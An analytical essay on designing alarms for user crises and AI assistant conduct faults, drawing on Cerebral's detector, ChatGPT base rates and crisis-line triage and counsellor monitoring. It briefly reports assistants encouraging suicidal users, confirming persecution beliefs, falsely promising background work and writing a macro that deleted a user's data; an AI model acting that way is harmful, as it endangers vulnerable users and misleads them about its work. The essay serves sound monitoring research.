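If the monitor raises an alert, there is a 1 − p chance that the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). If it raises no alert, the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). Raising the alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

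p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The alarm threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

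The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because a calibrated probability already takes it into account. Where crises are rarer, the same ambiguous sentence gets a lower probability, but the threshold it has to reach stays the same. The base rate does appear in the formula for positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

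The numerator of that fraction is the share of all messages that are real crises and trigger an alert, and the denominator is the share that trigger any alert.

A threshold of 0.048 is the probability that the weakest alert to get through is real. A good detector gives most real crises a much higher score, so more than 4.8% of all alerts will be real.

### Cerebral's crisis detector

Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, launched a detector in 2022 to find crisis messages in patients' chats with their clinicians. These chats cover everything from appointments to suicidal thoughts. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the detector worked. Crisis messages were those that indicated possible thoughts of suicide or of killing someone, domestic violence, or self-injury without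 suicidal intent, as well as ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

The detector first kept only messages that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A simple statistical model then scored those messages by their wording. Every ten minutes, a script posted the messages that scored above the threshold to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists read them and pressed a button to record whether each alert was appropriate.

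To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussion, they settled on 20. This is a good question because staff can picture 20 messages much more easily than the equivalent probability of 0.048.

The question covers only the reviewers' time, though. At Cerebral that was probably the main drawback of a false alarm, since patients were writing to staff anyway. But no one else reads most conversations with a general chatbot, so a false alarm also exposes a private conversation. A company that took this loss of privacy into account would accept fewer than 20 false alarms to avoid one miss, and would set a higher threshold.

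If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 0.048. The published threshold is 0.01, which would be right if a miss were 99 times as bad. The team chose the threshold that minimized the weighted total of misses and false alarms on its own data. That method agrees with the formula only when the model is well calibrated, and Cerebral's model was not. About a third of its training messages were crises, compared with roughly 1 in 18 of the messages the word filter passed to it in October 2022. During the first month it overstated the odds of a crisis about fourfold, so a score of roughly 0.17 corresponded to a real probability of 0.048. Anyone who uses the formula should first recalibrate the scores on ordinary traffic.

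In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages (the paper gives 120,471 in some places, probably a slip), and 9,795 of them contained a listed phrase. The published rates imply about 780 alerts, of which 516 were real and 266 false, so the positive predictive value was 66%. With 17 known misses, sensitivity was about 97%.

That sensitivity may be too high because nobody reviewed the messages that triggered no alert. Specialists marked every alert, so the false alarms were easy to count. Misses were recorded only if staff came across a crisis message and passed it to the specialists, as Cerebral's policy required, to be entered in a spreadsheet. The study treated all other messages without an alert as harmless, including any crisis message that both the detector and the staff overlooked. If one in 2,000 of the messages without an alert were such a crisis message (an assumed figure), there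 would be about 51 more misses, and sensitivity would be 88%.

The paper's figures for misses also conflict. Its table of message characteristics lists 28 crisis messages that contained none of the 275 phrases, but its review of the 17 misses includes only 4 such messages. The published sensitivity is consistent with the count of 4. If the count were 28, sensitivity would be about 93%.

A threshold of 0.01 is also hard to reconcile with October's results. The harmless messages that month had a median score of 0.019, so more than half of those that got past the filter should have triggered an alert, but only about 3% did. In an earlier test on 481 labelled messages, the detector had flagged about 88% of the harmless ones. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the test messages, some of which came from patients in the week before a recorded crisis and were therefore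 hard to tell from real crises. But most of the harmless messages in the labelled pool came from a random sample of messages that had passed the filter, much like October's. A higher working threshold in October would explain both the low alert rate and the difference from the earlier test, as would some change when the team retrained the model before launch. In either case, 0.01 would be a poor threshold for others to copy.

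The detector's clearest benefit was speed. In October, the daily median time from a patient sending a flagged message to a specialist triaging it was between 8 and 13 minutes. An internal analysis found that responses to chat messages had previously taken more than 9 hours on average. The comparison slightly favors the detector, because it sets a median for flagged messages against an average that seems to include routine ones, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the remaining delay came from the script, which ran only every ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with a message within a minute of it reaching Slack. The study did not measure whether patients benefited.

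### The same detector at ChatGPT's base rate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages for possible psychosis or mania, and 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group.

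OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes such cases as rare but gives no number. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. If the 0.15% still held then, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

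The table applies Cerebral's sensitivity to a million messages. The specificity of 0.9974 covers all of Cerebral's patient messages, including those the word filter discarded.

| Base rate | Specificity | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52% (Cerebral) | 0.9974 | 5,036 | 2,596 | 66% |
| 0.05% (ChatGPT) | 0.9974 | 484 | 2,608 | 16% |
| 0.05% (ChatGPT) | 0.999 | 484 | 1,000 | 33% |
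| 0.05% (ChatGPT) | 0.97 | 484 | 29,985 | 1.6% |

The detector is the same in the first two rows, but the share of alerts that are real falls from about two in three to about one in six because crises are ten times rarer in the second. The last row shows the easy mistake of applying the specificity of 0.97 from the study's main results to the whole system. That figure covers only messages that had already passed the word filter, so a buyer who made this mistake would expect more than ten times as many false alarms as the system would produce.

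These are illustrations, not forecasts. ChatGPT receives many messages about spreadsheets, which a monitor should easily avoid flagging, but it also receives song lyrics, crime fiction and essays about suicide prevention, which Cerebral's patients presumably seldom sent to their clinicians. The specificity of Verily's filter fell by 13 percentage points on another set of test messages.

Cerebral's staff would have accepted 20 false alarms per real crisis, so one real alert in six, or about five false alarms per real crisis, is well within their standard. The difficulty is the number of alerts. Even with no false alarms, spending an assumed five minutes on each of the 1.35 million users would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the actual review team as tiny and unable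 to keep up.

OpenAI's estimates also depend on detectors, and raw alert counts can exaggerate how common something is. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation model to look for users who were hostile to the assistant. Together they flagged 3.00% of user messages, but correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.90%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It doesn't explain whether or how it corrected its own figures, but it warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

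### Scoring messages or scoring people

A threshold that rarely flags a harmless message can still flag many harmless users, because one person may send hundreds of messages. With a specificity of 0.9974 per message, a harmless user who sends 200 messages (an assumed number) has about a 41% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who writes horror stories will set off the detector repeatedly while most people never do. This means fewer people are falsely flagged, but the horror writer is flagged again and again.

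Weak evidence also accumulates across messages. Suppose a user sends 20 messages, each with a 3% probability of being a crisis message when read alone, which is below the 4.8% alert threshold. If the probabilities were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was a crisis message, but if the messages all repeated one ambiguous phrase, the chance might still be about 3%. A monitor that scores each message separately can't distinguish these cases and raises no alert in either.

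OpenAI's May 2026 update describes conversations in which a request seems ordinary until it is read alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a different conversation. To help ChatGPT recognize these cases, OpenAI gives it short notes about earlier safety-relevant messages. A monitor could similarly use everything it is allowed to read to estimate the probability that the user is in danger, then apply the threshold to that estimate. In the Raine case, as the complaint describes it, this would have produced a single, steadily rising estimate of the boy's risk instead of 377 separate flags.

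### One alarm for two jobs

The threshold formula also shows why crises and conduct faults need separate alarm thresholds. Suppose a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as Cerebral's staff decided, and a missed conduct fault is 3 times as bad. (The 3 is an assumption, and may be too high for an irritating but harmless habit.) The threshold is then 0.048 for a crisis and 0.25 for a conduct fault, so a probability of 0.10 should trigger an alert for a possible crisis but not for a possible conduct fault.

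Now take 1,000 conversations with a 0.10 probability of a crisis and no sign of a conduct fault, and another 1,000 with a 0.10 probability of a conduct fault and no sign of a crisis. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the possible policies cost this much:

| | Alert on all 2,000 | Alert on none | Alert only on the possible crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible crises | 900 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Possible conduct faults | 900 | 300 | 300 |
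| Total | 1,800 | 2,300 | 1,200 |

The policy in the last column has the lowest cost, but a single alarm can't carry it out. The alarm gives all 2,000 conversations the same score of 0.10 for "something is wrong here", so any threshold flags either all of them or none. Improving the model's accuracy would not solve this, because the example's scores are already perfectly calibrated.

A single alarm can work if possible crises count for more in the combined score. To calculate that score, however, the monitor needs a separate probability for each problem. It would then be one monitor with two outputs, and there would be little reason not to show both to the person who receives the alert.

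Conduct probably needs more than one threshold. Encouraging a suicidal user and making a rude remark are both conduct faults, but missing the first is much worse. A ratio of 20 to 1 would, if anything, be too low for that fault, so it would make sense to score it separately.

### What the alert sets off

So far, a false alarm has wasted a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If an alert triggers something other than a review, the harm from a false alarm changes, and so does the benefit lost when the monitor misses a real case. The figures below are all assumed, and their unit is the harm from one needless review.

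| Action | Cost if the user is not in danger | Benefit lost if the user is in danger and nobody acts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | 1 | 20 | 0.048 |
| Send the police | 200 | 50 | 0.80 |

A company can show a banner on quite weak evidence, because a needless one is only a minor annoyance. It needs stronger evidence to call the police, since a needless visit can frighten a whole household and may leave the user unwilling to confide in anyone again. Readers can substitute their own numbers, but only unusual ones would make the two thresholds equal.

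OpenAI's practice fits this pattern, although the company has not published its thresholds. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users in distress and tells them to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. In August 2025, OpenAI reserved police referrals for cases where human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

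Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. The total comes to about 15 referrals a week. Without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered, no one can tell whether OpenAI sets a high threshold for referral or finds few credible threats.

A monitor can use a low threshold for review and a high one for calling the police. Suppose an alert has a 0.05 probability of being a real threat. The reviewer might read the conversation, learn that the user is quoting a film, and close the case, or might find a named victim and a date, which raises the probability above 0.80. The first alert only has to justify a few minutes of reading. If every alert automatically went to the police, the same detector at ChatGPT's base rate would send them to the wrong person about five times out of six.

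### How often assistants fail in ordinary use

The base rate for danger in users is uncertain, but OpenAI has published an estimate. There is no comparable figure for bad replies to those users. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to count the conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A public database of AI incidents, which relies on news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few were reports about large groups of users. That range is too wide to give a designer a useful base rate.

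In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that an update cut replies that fell short of its standards on self-harm and suicide by 65% in real traffic, but it didn't give the rates before and after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and one from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but they would call for very different monitors.

OpenAI does publish absolute scores for its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model gave an acceptable answer to 93.3% of test prompts about self-harm intent and 89.0% of those asking for self-harm instructions. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so multiplying the remaining 7 to 11% by the number of users in danger would not reliably estimate how many get an unacceptable answer.

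Measured rates of broader kinds of fault in real use differ enormously. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the authors work. The tool looked for replies that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that were not really their own. The most common severe risk was of distorting the user's view of reality, which Anthropic estimates was present in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations.

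*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* reports a much higher figure, but only for health advice. Raters judged about one in five real health conversations from four countries in the Global South to be high-risk, even without considering the user's background. The rate rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which may be because people bring harder questions to better models or because the advice became riskier.

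The highest flag rate comes from *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which 45 people used chatbots with a browser extension that warned them about problems. The extension's AI auditor flagged about two in five of 6,674 replies. Many flags were for common and fairly mild reliability problems.

A rate of two in five replies is more than 500 times a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations. The gap is this large because the studies count different things, and one counts replies while the others count conversations, not because assistants vary that much. No one can say how often an assistant fails without first defining a failure, and that definition affects the value of a conduct alarm more than almost any improvement to the detector. ASTRA caught 68% of rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks with a specificity of 99%. With that accuracy, 94% of alerts would be real for a fault with a base rate of one in five,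 but only 6% would be real for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

The most common faults hardly need an alarm. If two in five replies have some small defect, a company learns more from reading a few hundred replies than from sending reviewers millions of alerts. Alarms make sense for rare, serious faults, but the low base rate of those faults again means that false alarms can outnumber real ones.

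### Checking replies only where a user was flagged

A cascade deals with rare events by narrowing the search to where they are more common. Cerebral's word filter, for example, discarded about 90% of the messages, which raised the share of crises among the rest from about 0.5% to 5.4%. But it missed either 4 or 28 crisis messages because they contained none of the listed phrases.

The same approach works very well for inadequate replies to a crisis, because they can occur only where there is a crisis. If 10% of replies to crisis messages are inadequate, there would be 50 inadequate replies per million messages at ChatGPT's base rate. This example also assumes that the conduct check catches 74% of them, as ASTRA did, and has a specificity of 99%.

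| Per million messages | Check every reply | Check only replies to flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| Replies checked | 1,000,000 | 3,092 |
| Inadequate replies caught | 37 | 36 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 54% |

The cascade misses one more inadequate reply but removes nearly all the false alarms. It also needs only a tiny fraction of the computing, so the company could use a slower and better model for the conduct check. The cascade misses more inadequate replies if the danger monitor is less sensitive than Cerebral's.

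For other faults the gain is smaller. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then work out whether the assistant was to blame. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior. Doubling the base rate from an assumed 1% to 2% would still raise the share of real alerts from 41% to 58% for a detector with ASTRA's figures for rude remarks.

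But if the mood worsens in 5% of conversations (also assumed), those conversations contain only about 10% of the violations. A monitor that checked only those conversations would miss the other 90% or so. If it checked only users flagged for a crisis, it would miss even more. Several of Sheahan's examples involve no crisis. One assistant insisted on outdated information about an earthquake the user had just felt. Another promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and let the user wait for hours. A third wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data. The judges found these cases because the users were annoyed, but a danger monitor would have had no reason to raise an alert.

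User annoyance is also an unreliable trigger, because some faults please the user. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or choices. In some of these, the assistant had confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. A cascade triggered by annoyance could miss such a conversation for weeks. Signs of vulnerability would be a better trigger, since the study found that the potential for this kind of harm generally rose with the user's vulnerability. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, few enough to check closely.

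Adding a second detector does not always make alerts more reliable. In the study of hostile users, 39.5% of the messages flagged only by the word list were really hostile to the assistant, compared with 35% of those flagged by both the word list and the moderation model. Of the messages flagged only by the moderation model, 8.1% were hostile. Requiring the moderation model to agree with the word list therefore discarded real cases without making the alerts more reliable.

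A company that uses a cascade to find inadequate replies to a crisis can look for other conduct faults by also running the conduct check on a random sample of all conversations. The sample will contain few of the rarest faults, but it doesn't depend on the user being in danger, upset, or aware that anything went wrong.

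## How crisis lines sort callers and check counsellors

Crisis lines have had to assess how much danger each caller is in and check the quality of their counsellors' work since long before there were chatbots. Researchers have used something close to a combined monitor. In silent monitoring, a trained listener rates both the caller and the counsellor without taking part in the call.

Most of the evidence comes from two American services. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until July 2022, is a network of more than 200 local crisis centres that answer calls, texts and chats. Crisis Text Line is a charity whose volunteers have counselled people by text message since 2013.

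### Deciding whom to answer first

Crisis Text Line's counsellors once read through the whole queue and picked whoever seemed worst off, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *using data to help people in distress get help faster*. The charity's first triage software moved texters to the top if their opening messages contained any of 50 words. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but could miss someone on the way to a dangerous place who used none of the 50 words.

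The replacement learned from the counsellors, who fill in a survey after each conversation that includes the texter's level of risk. The software compared those ratings with the texters' first few messages and scored each word or phrase by its pointwise mutual information with high risk:

score = log₂ (share of high-risk conversations containing the phrase ÷ share of all conversations containing it)

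If a phrase appears in 2% of all conversations and 12% of high-risk ones (assumed figures), its score is log₂ 6, or about 2.6. A phrase equally common in both groups scores 0.

On more than 45,000 new conversations, this method gave 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and a 13% lower miss rate. The charity also reports 90.2% accuracy, but accuracy is a weak measure when few texters are at risk. Software that flagged nobody would be 97% accurate if 3% of texters were at imminent risk.

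A later version used several neural networks. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, which describes a surge in December 2017, this version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and the charity could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. Caring Magazine reported that high-risk texters waited 39 seconds on average during an earlier surge, when the number of texters quadrupled in the two days after a US election. According to the Chronicle, waits also shortened for everyone else, perhaps because counsellors no longer spent time reading the queue.

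These waiting times are impressive, but none of the accounts includes comparable figures from before the software was introduced. Extra staff must also have helped shorten the waits, since hundreds of volunteers logged on during the December surge.

A false alarm in this system does very little harm. One texter gets an answer sooner than necessary and the others wait slightly longer, but a counsellor was going to talk to all of them anyway. The charity can therefore set a very low threshold. A chatbot company can't use the same threshold if a human reviewer opens a private conversation only when there is an alert.

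The order of the queue matters more when a service can't answer everyone, because a low place could mean no answer. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 report that the Lifeline was responding to only about half of the people who tried to reach it by chat.

### From counsellor to supervisor to emergency services

In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Nancy Lublin, then Crisis Text Line's chief executive, described three levels of care. The first is the software, the second is a volunteer with about 30 hours of training, and the third is a paid supervisor with a relevant master's degree.

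Each supervisor watches three to 20 live conversations and can step in when a volunteer needs help, according to Counseling Today's *crisis counseling via text* (2021). Supervisors also have access to the texter's phone number, which they need to arrange outside help. If the volunteer can't calm a suicidal crisis, the supervisor contacts emergency services, according to Crisis Text Line's *The impact of online crisis volunteers* (2024).

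Crisis Text Line considers a texter at imminent risk if they have suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. In the charity's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023), about 20% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts and 3% involved imminent risk. Counsellors de-escalated 69% of the imminent cases during the conversation. The remaining 31% make up about 0.9% of all conversations, which fits the charity's statement that 99% end without an "active rescue".

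988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone, even callers who haven't mentioned suicide, whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. It recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. Counsellors use the second question to establish whether it is safe to carry on talking or whether somebody has to act first.

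When a caller is at imminent risk, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) requires counsellors to rely first on the caller's own efforts to stay safe, then on the least invasive outside help that would work. Counsellors may send emergency services against the caller's wishes only as a last resort, when the caller can't or won't act to stay safe or has already begun an attempt, and in those cases they must do so.

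*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, by Gould, Lake and colleagues, is the most detailed study of these decisions. In 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a report after every call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Of these 491 calls, they sent police or an ambulance with the caller's cooperation in 19.1% and without it in 24.6%. In 39.1%, the risk fell enough during the call that they didn't need to send anyone.

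Larger and more recent collections give similar figures. The table combines that study with data from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024). Some calls may be counted in more than one of the last three rows.

| Source of the reports | Imminent-risk calls | Emergency services sent with agreement | Sent without agreement | Sent, as a share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
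| Eight centres, 2012 | 491 | 19.1% | 24.6% | Not reported |
| Local centres, late 2019 to 2023 | 66,209 | 25.3% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| National backup centres, mid-2019 to 2023 | 37,924 | 26.7% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| 163 centres, April to September 2021 | 15,697 | 26.4% | 25.8% | 1.6% |

Few callers overall receive an emergency visit, but about half of those at imminent risk do. The newer percentages are approximate because centres reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, and some dispatches may have been for calls not counted as imminent risk.

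Centres also vary widely around this average. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The centres probably had very different thresholds for dispatch, since any difference between their callers was probably not that large.

In the 2012 study, volunteers took some action without the caller's consent in 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. The comparison didn't adjust for how much danger the callers were in, and volunteers may have had harder calls, so Acosta and colleagues go too far in treating the difference as evidence that volunteers gave worse care.

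The counsellor's relationship with the caller may also matter. Counsellors acted without consent in 18.2% of calls when they felt the caller was engaging with them, and in 53.7% when they felt the caller was not. The most desperate callers may engage least. But a clumsy conversation may also leave the counsellor with no option except the police, in which case the counsellor's own fault has made the escalation worse.

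### What software learns from escalation decisions

Crisis lines would like to predict which suicidal people are in immediate danger. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, using 3,309 chats involving suicidal thoughts from Sahar, an Israeli online service run by volunteers. They classed 312 of the chats as "imminent risk" because the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had decided together, during the chat, to bring in the police or the online child protection bureau.

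The team built word lists for 38 psychological categories, such as loneliness and tolerance of pain, counted how often each category came up in each chat, and fitted a statistical model to the counts. The model caught 49.2% of the imminent cases, and 46.7% of its alerts were correct. The strongest predictor was talk of a specific plan and an intention to carry it out.

This is far below the scores of Verily's filter or Cerebral's detector, but the Israeli system had a much harder task. It had to distinguish among suicidal people, while the other two had to separate people in crisis from people asking about appointments. A company that wants to know which flagged users need help within the hour faces the harder task, and shouldn't expect the accuracy that vendors report for the easier one.

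Individual warning signs don't transfer well between services either. In the Israeli chats, talk of depressive symptoms made escalation less likely. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, found that mentions of depressed mood were more typical of text-based crisis counselling conversations that ended in an emergency intervention. The languages, word lists and statistical methods differ, so each result may be right for its own service, but it would be unwise to write such signs into a monitor by hand.

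Low and colleagues also found that the texter tended to write more than the counsellor in conversations that ended in an intervention. A monitor would have to read both sides to detect this, and message length alone wouldn't show whether the texter was describing an emergency at length or the counsellor was barely answering.

The Israeli model's training labels recorded when staff escalated, not who went on to attempt suicide. Crisis Text Line's software was likewise trained on counsellors' ratings. If counsellors tend to overlook a certain kind of caller, software trained on their decisions will miss the same callers and still score well when tested against those decisions.

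Counsellors overlook some suicidal people. In a 2007 study of eight US crisis centres by Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, interviewers followed up callers whom staff had classed as not suicidal, and nearly 12% reported suicidal thoughts during the call or since. Some of those thoughts may have begun after the call, so the figure may include callers whom staff classed correctly. At Sahar, three clinical psychologists reread 600 chats and agreed fairly well with the volunteers' classification (kappa 0.73), but not well enough to assume each label is correct.

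Sorting callers and checking counsellors are linked because a crisis line's record of who was in danger also reflects how its counsellors behaved. A counsellor's mistake can therefore make the record wrong about a caller's danger.

### Listening in on counsellors

The best-known check on counsellors is a pair of 2007 studies by the psychologist Brian Mishara and his colleagues, whose observers listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 US centres. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews the results for the 1,431 crisis calls that the team analysed.

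*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, summarises research on crisis line calls in which counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of calls. When callers reported such thoughts, counsellors failed to ask 46% of them whether they had a plan. In 15.6% of calls, the counsellor fell below the researchers' minimum standard, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill himself.

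The gap between 50.5% and 15.6% comes from the choice of standard. A counsellor could evidently meet the minimum standard without asking about suicide. If the standard had required counsellors to ask every caller about suicide, as the Lifeline has done since 2007, at least half of the same calls would have failed.

German practice makes the point even more sharply. Heinz, Mergl and colleagues (2019), in *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, surveyed 893 counsellors at Germany's main crisis line, which promises anonymity and does not oblige counsellors to start a rescue. Exactly one of them said that they ask about suicide in every call. About a quarter ask only if the caller raises it. Only 3.6% had called an ambulance or the police in their most recent call with someone at risk. An American reviewer would fail almost all of these counsellors, although they were following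 their own service's rules. (The response rate was 10.5%, so the exact shares are shaky.)

Mishara's team also found that empathy, respect, a supportive approach, good contact and solving problems together with the caller were associated with better outcomes by the end of the call. Active listening, which includes reflecting the caller's words and feelings back to them, was not. This should concern anyone who builds a conduct monitor for chatbots, because language models restate users' feelings fluently and constantly. A monitor that gave credit for this would give high scores to the validation spirals that Chandra and colleagues describe.

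The same observers rated the counsellor's manner and the caller's improvement, which weakens the evidence for a link between them. An observer who has just heard a warm, patient counsellor may well hear more relief in the caller's voice, so some of the association could come from the observer's bias. This problem matters for combined monitors in general, because they also judge both sides of a conversation.

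A later randomised trial by Madelyn Gould's team avoids part of this problem. The team staggered the introduction of a suicide intervention course across 17 Lifeline centres and had silent monitors rate 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 74% higher with trained counsellors. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these counsellors simply had easier callers, but it doesn't remove the listener's bias, because the monitors again rated both speakers.

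RAND, an American research organisation, sent two raters to listen to 241 calls at ten California crisis centres in 2014. Counsellors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent ones and 21% about past attempts. Counsellors at one centre asked 13% of callers about current thoughts and those at another asked every caller, although the same national association had accredited all ten centres. The counsellors knew somebody might be listening, so the usual rates may be lower.

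Counsellors seem to ask about suicidal thoughts more often when an explicit rule requires it. Hoffberg and colleagues report that counsellors at centres in the Lifeline network, which had such a rule, asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because centres that join the network may be better run to begin with.

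Most of this evidence is weak. Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the 33 studies they found as having a high risk of bias, partly because many left out the callers in the most danger. Only three looked at online chat and none at text messages, the formats closest to a chatbot. The low rates of asking about suicide are among the more reliable findings, because a listener only has to notice whether the counsellor asked.

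### One form for both speakers

RAND's raters used a single form to assess both the caller and the counsellor on each call, and the two assessments were closely connected. For each question about suicide, the rater recorded whether the caller was suicidal, whether the counsellor asked or the caller volunteered it, and, if the answer was yes, whether the counsellor followed it up. The rater couldn't judge the follow-up without first knowing whether the caller was suicidal. The rater filled in a section on safety plans only if somebody was at imminent risk. Other sections covered the counsellor's empathy, respect and rapport, and the caller's distress at the start and end of the call.

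Some items, such as whether the counsellor criticised the caller, don't depend on the caller's risk. But for decisions that could save a life, the same listener has to judge both the caller and the counsellor.

A caller's distress is easier to judge consistently than most aspects of a counsellor's response. Jaycox and colleagues had two raters score the same 18 calls and reported their agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement on the caller's distress was 0.92 at the start of the call and 0.79 at the end. For seven aspects of the counsellor's response, agreement ranged from 0.00 (whether the counsellor discussed feelings with the caller) to 0.60 (whether the counsellor connected with the caller). But agreement on referrals was 0.89, probably because a referral either suits the caller's needs or doesn't.

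Eighteen calls is a tiny sample, but the pattern matches what Areias and colleagues found for chatbot conversations. This is one more reason to keep the two ratings separate.

The Lifeline also has a single form for assessing both the caller and the counsellor, which its centres can use whenever a counsellor has sent emergency services. Reviewers record whether the caller was actually at imminent risk, and whether the counsellor built rapport, tried to calm the situation, sought consent and exhausted the alternatives. They also note whether the counsellor needs more training.

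### Two speeds, often with the same supervisor

A rescue decision and a review of the counsellor's work can start from the same facts, but they happen at different speeds.

| | Watching the caller's risk | Checking the counsellor's work |
|---|---|---|
| When | During the conversation, starting in the first few minutes | Mostly afterwards |
| Which conversations | All of them | A sample, plus every one that led to a dispatch |
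| Who | The counsellor, with a supervisor | A supervisor and the staff involved, or an outside listener |
| What follows | A safety plan, a mobile crisis team, or police and ambulance | Feedback, training or a change of policy |

The sources support a difference in speed between rescue decisions and reviews of staff conduct. 988 Lifeline recommends holding the review after the stress of the crisis has passed, so that staff can think about what they did, but a rescue decision should not wait that long.

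The evidence that different people do the two jobs is weaker. At Crisis Text Line, the same supervisor helps a struggling volunteer and contacts emergency services. At a Lifeline centre, the review after a dispatch includes a supervisor and everyone who took part in the decision, and the guidance doesn't require that supervisor to be new to the case. The review is therefore useful as a debriefing but poor as an independent check. Only the outside researchers who did the silent monitoring were really separate.

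Even the people assessing counsellors sometimes had to respond to danger themselves. RAND's raters could contact a supervisor if a call ended with someone still at imminent risk, and their form recorded what happened next, including whether the rater's intervention prompted a rescue. Mishara's team started only two rescues in 1,431 calls, both because the counsellors had not. Anyone who reviews an AI assistant's conduct also needs a way to raise an emergency, and needs to read conversations soon enough for help to reach the user in time.

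Checking everyday conduct also takes fewer conversations than checking rescues. RAND's 241 calls were enough to establish that counsellors often skip the required questions, but only five of the calls were urgent, and only one of those five callers had already begun an attempt. So few cases provide almost no evidence about rescues, which is a good reason for the Lifeline to review every dispatch.

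Reviewing only the calls where counsellors sent emergency help can reveal rescues that were unnecessary or heavy-handed, but not callers who needed rescue and didn't get it. Mishara's observers heard 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress. Counsellors sent help in six, and in another eight the caller changed their mind. In the other 19, the observers heard nothing that reduced the danger. They found these cases only because they listened to calls regardless of how they ended. The cases led the Lifeline to write its policy on imminent risk.

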